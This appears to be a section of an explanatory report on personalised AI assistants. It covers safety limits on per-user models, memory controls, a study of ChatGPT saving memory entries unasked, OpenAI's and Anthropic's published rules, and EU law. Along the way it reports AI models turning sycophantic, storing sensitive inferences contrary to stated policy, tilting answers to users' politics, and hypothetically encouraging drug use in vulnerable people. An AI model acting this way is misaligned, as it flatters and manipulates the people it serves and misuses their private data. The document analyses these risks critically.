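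The hard cases are in Gârbacea's middle category. Suppose a user wants advice on her marriage that follows her religion's teaching. If the company refuses, it imposes its own values on her, but if it adapts without limit, the assistant may encourage her to stay with a violent husband. Gârbacea argues that the limits should come from open deliberation and that people should be able to contest them, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. She doesn't detail this process, so the company decides in the meantime.

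### Building the limits

The most direct technical limit is a shared safety score that no personal score can override. The system first discards every answer that fails a common standard and then picks the user's favourite from the rest:

choose the y with the highest r(x, y, u) among answers with s(x, y) ≥ c

Here r is the personal score, s is a safety score that ignores the user, and c is the minimum safety score allowed. Adding r and s would be a weaker safeguard. Suppose a harmful answer has r = 5 and s = −3, while a harmless one has r = 1 and s = 0. The totals are 2 and 1, so the harmful answer wins. With c = −1, the harmful answer is ruled out however high its r.

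The untested safety filter that Cai and colleagues suggested is a limit of this kind, but it would sometimes make mistakes. If all sixteen drafts are harmful and the filter wrongly passes 1% of harmful drafts, at least one gets through about 15% of the time. A system that writes more drafts therefore needs a more accurate filter.

A developer could also cap how far a personal model may move from the shared one. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

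D = Σ π_u(y) · log(π_u(y)/π₀(y))

π_u(y) is the probability that the user's model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the shared model's probability, and the sum covers all possible answers. Penalties on this distance are standard in training, but a cap on it is a poor safety limit. Suppose the cap is 0.02 and the shared model writes blunt notes half the time. The novelist's model can raise that share only to about 60%. Under the same cap, a harmful answer that the shared model gives once in 1,000 times could become about twelve times as common.

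It would be better to cap the ratio, for example by requiring that no answer becomes more than twice as likely as in the shared model. Blunt notes could then rise from 50% to 100%, while the harmful answer could rise only to 2 in 1,000. This cap would disadvantage people with rare tastes. If 1% of the shared model's notes contain jokes in the margins, a novelist who loves them could get them only 2% of the time. The developer also has to compare the personal model with a fixed shared model. If the comparison is with last month's personal model, the probability of the harmful answer could double every month.

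Another option is to confine personal weights to style. A system with shared features and personal weights could let each user reweight features such as formality and length, while keeping the weights on accuracy and safety the same for everyone. But nobody labels the learned features in advance, and a feature that looks like gentleness may also reward leaving out bad news. This limit is also hard to impose on a written profile, because the language model reads the whole text and a remark about tone may affect its verdict.

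Stored preferences could also have expiry dates. *PersistBench* (2026) tested whether long-term memories leak into unrelated subjects and whether they make answers sycophantic. Answers were most sycophantic when they involved validating the user's identity. How well a model avoided these harms was only weakly related to how well it used helpful memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. A developer who tests only for harm could therefore end up with an assistant that ignores useful memories.

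A single expiry date for everything would be dangerous, because a user may still have a nut allergy that nobody has mentioned for a year. The system could let tastes expire but ask before dropping anything that affects the user's safety. Giving less weight to old choices has worked in simulations where preferences change, but there seems to be no published test of expiry dates, capped ratios or style-only weights as safeguards for real users.

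### What users can control

Gârbacea argues that users should be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, reset the whole profile, and state preferences that override inferred ones. Seeing the profile would expose many errors, such as the golf course photos that make a parent look like a golfer. Pausing it would let users see how it changes the responses they get. The novelist could ask for notes on the same chapter with and without her profile and notice that only one version tells her to cut four pages.

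These controls work best on written profiles, because she can't read a vector. Even in a written profile, deleting a line doesn't necessarily remove the chats the system inferred it from, or undo any training that used them. Controls that work after the fact also help only if she knows there is something to correct.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied how ChatGPT selects what to save. Eighty regular users requested copies of their ChatGPT data under EU data-protection law and donated them to the researchers. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of them. The researchers searched the message behind each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found such a request for only 84 entries (4%) and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked.

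The search may have missed some requests, because the search words the paper lists are English and 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if it missed two-thirds of the requests, ChatGPT would have created nearly nine in ten entries without being asked.

GPT-4o labelled 52% of the entries as containing something psychological, such as a user's fear of failure. It labelled 28% as containing personal data under EU law, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health. These shares are rough, because GPT-4o's labels for the legal categories matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. Still, OpenAI stated in its documentation that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

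Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in the user's conversations. The rest included some guesses. *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (Tech Times UK, 2026), a press report on the study, describes a user who asked for bands similar to Nirvana. ChatGPT recorded that this person likes Nirvana, which is likely but not certain. The report also points out that the 96% figure doesn't show that users lacked controls or that OpenAI broke its own policies.

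OpenAI told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so people who left memory on had in some sense agreed to the feature. But they hadn't agreed to each entry, and few would expect a request for career advice to become a lasting note about fear of failure. Asking permission for every entry would be tiresome, because people who had any entries had about 32 each. Asking only about the specially protected 7% would have meant about two questions per person.

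OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory after this study, so the figures apply to an earlier system. The new design relies even less on explicit requests from users, which makes it more important that they can see what it has stored.

### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI sets out its rules for adapting to users in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This resembles Kirk and colleagues' scheme, except that a company sets the outermost limit.

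*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the new rules on memory in OpenAI's Model Spec. A model shouldn't use information about someone merely because it is available, or treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. Information should also stay in its proper setting. For example, if a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, it mustn't reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

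The revision also removed most of the detailed style rules, so that style can depend more on each user's preferences. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), limited personalisation by committing the company's own products to never letting it override any principle above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind of default.

On users' long-term interests, the new text of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and may raise these considerations, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. If the novelist is about to send an angry email to her editor, the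 assistant can suggest waiting until morning, but should help her send it if she still wants to.

This supports reminding Alice of her plan and then letting her choose. It doesn't clearly settle how much weight her earlier instruction should have if she hasn't reconsidered it. Mowshowitz criticises the document more generally for using examples with obvious answers, which teach little about difficult cases.

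Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which plays a central part in training Claude. It asks Claude to weigh people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should avoid flattery and shouldn't encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may be happy to rely on Claude for it, but someone who has said they want to learn programming may not be. This is close to the informed-preference view of whose preferences count, and it has the same difficulty, because Claude has to guess what the person would endorse.

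People can hold a company to rules it has published. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. But the rules describe intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models don't yet fully follow them. One of the new rules is especially demanding. According to Cornelißen, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Users currently have good reason to wonder, because models left out many useful options when they had a profile.

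Cornelißen suggests asking the model why it personalised an answer, since the rules require an honest explanation. But even an honest explanation may misidentify the details that affected the answer, so comparing answers with and without the profile is a better check.

### What the law requires

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation in a way that is likely to cause such harm. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. The amendments that the European Commission proposed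 in November 2025 didn't loosen this ban.

The ban covers the effects of a technique as well as its aims, so a company can't avoid it by saying it meant no harm. But the conditions are strict. A chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in vulnerable people might meet them, while one that gradually made the novelist prefer gentle notes almost certainly wouldn't. It is also unclear when a technique counts as purposefully manipulative if a system learned it from users' ratings and nobody chose it.

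The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. The Commission designates which services count as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A social network can comply by offering a chronological feed. The rule applies to recommender systems on designated services, so it doesn't give every chatbot user a right to unpersonalised answers. Such a right would be easy to describe, since the assistant would answer without using the profile.

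The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to the profile itself, because it covers information about an identifiable person even if a system inferred it. The novelist can therefore ask for a copy of what a company has inferred about her, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data deleted or object to the profiling. Her right to transfer data to another service is narrower. Under EU regulators' guidance, it covers data she provided, including records of her activity, but not what the company inferred from that data.

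EU law gives extra protection to inferences about sensitive traits. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for sensitive data applied. By the same reasoning, a memory entry that implies an illness can count as health data even if it doesn't name the illness. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process such data. It may not need consent to process ordinary preferences, because the GDPR also allows other grounds, such as the company's legitimate interests.

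The right to correction is easiest to use for facts. If the profile lists the novelist's home as London and she lives in Leeds, the error is clear. If it lists fear of failure as one of her traits, she may disagree, but neither she nor the company can easily prove who is right. Gârbacea proposes a rule that her own statement takes precedence, which would settle the matter in practice.

### One public or many

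Limits that protect each user may still allow harm to society. Kirk and colleagues worry that separately adapted models could divide people into groups that no longer share basic facts. They also hope such models could stop one set of values, often Western, from displacing the others. Gârbacea expects both effects and argues that neither a single shared model nor unlimited personalisation is safe for public debate.

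The evidence that personalisation divides people is indirect. Models shift their explanations towards a user's politics when they can infer them, and people become more certain of their views when those views are endorsed. But nobody seems to have measured whether personalised assistants make a population more polarised. Kirk and colleagues rely on comparisons with social media and online news, where people choose among things others have written. An assistant writes the answer, which could make the effect stronger, or weaker if it includes opposing arguments the person would never have looked for.

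The evidence that shared models make people's writing alike is somewhat more direct. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She blames training on merged preferences. However, companies also train models to be even-handed on such questions, which could have the same result, and a neutral essay doesn't prove that its writer has no opinion.

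Small effects could matter if they accumulate. If a shared assistant moved everyone's opinion 5% of the way towards the average each year, the spread of opinion would shrink to about 60% of its original size in ten years. If personalised assistants moved everyone 5% further from the average each year, the spread would grow to about 163%. Both rates are invented, and real opinions also respond to friends, news and events.

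Most per-user models also share one core model, so even two users with opposite profiles get their facts, and many of their errors, from the same source. An outlook missing from the core model's training data, like the novelist's love of jokes in the margins, may be missing from the responses to everyone who holds it. Personalisation could therefore divide people on the few issues that the system tracks and make them more alike on the rest.

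A system can protect a variety of views without causing division. People who disagree about rent control can still argue usefully if their assistants give them the same summary of the evidence. Gârbacea proposes maximising users' satisfaction subject to a minimum diversity of viewpoints, and notes that many people don't want a filter bubble. She also calls for independent audits. An auditor could run the reversed-profile test on factual questions with thousands of artificial profiles, without needing any real user's data.
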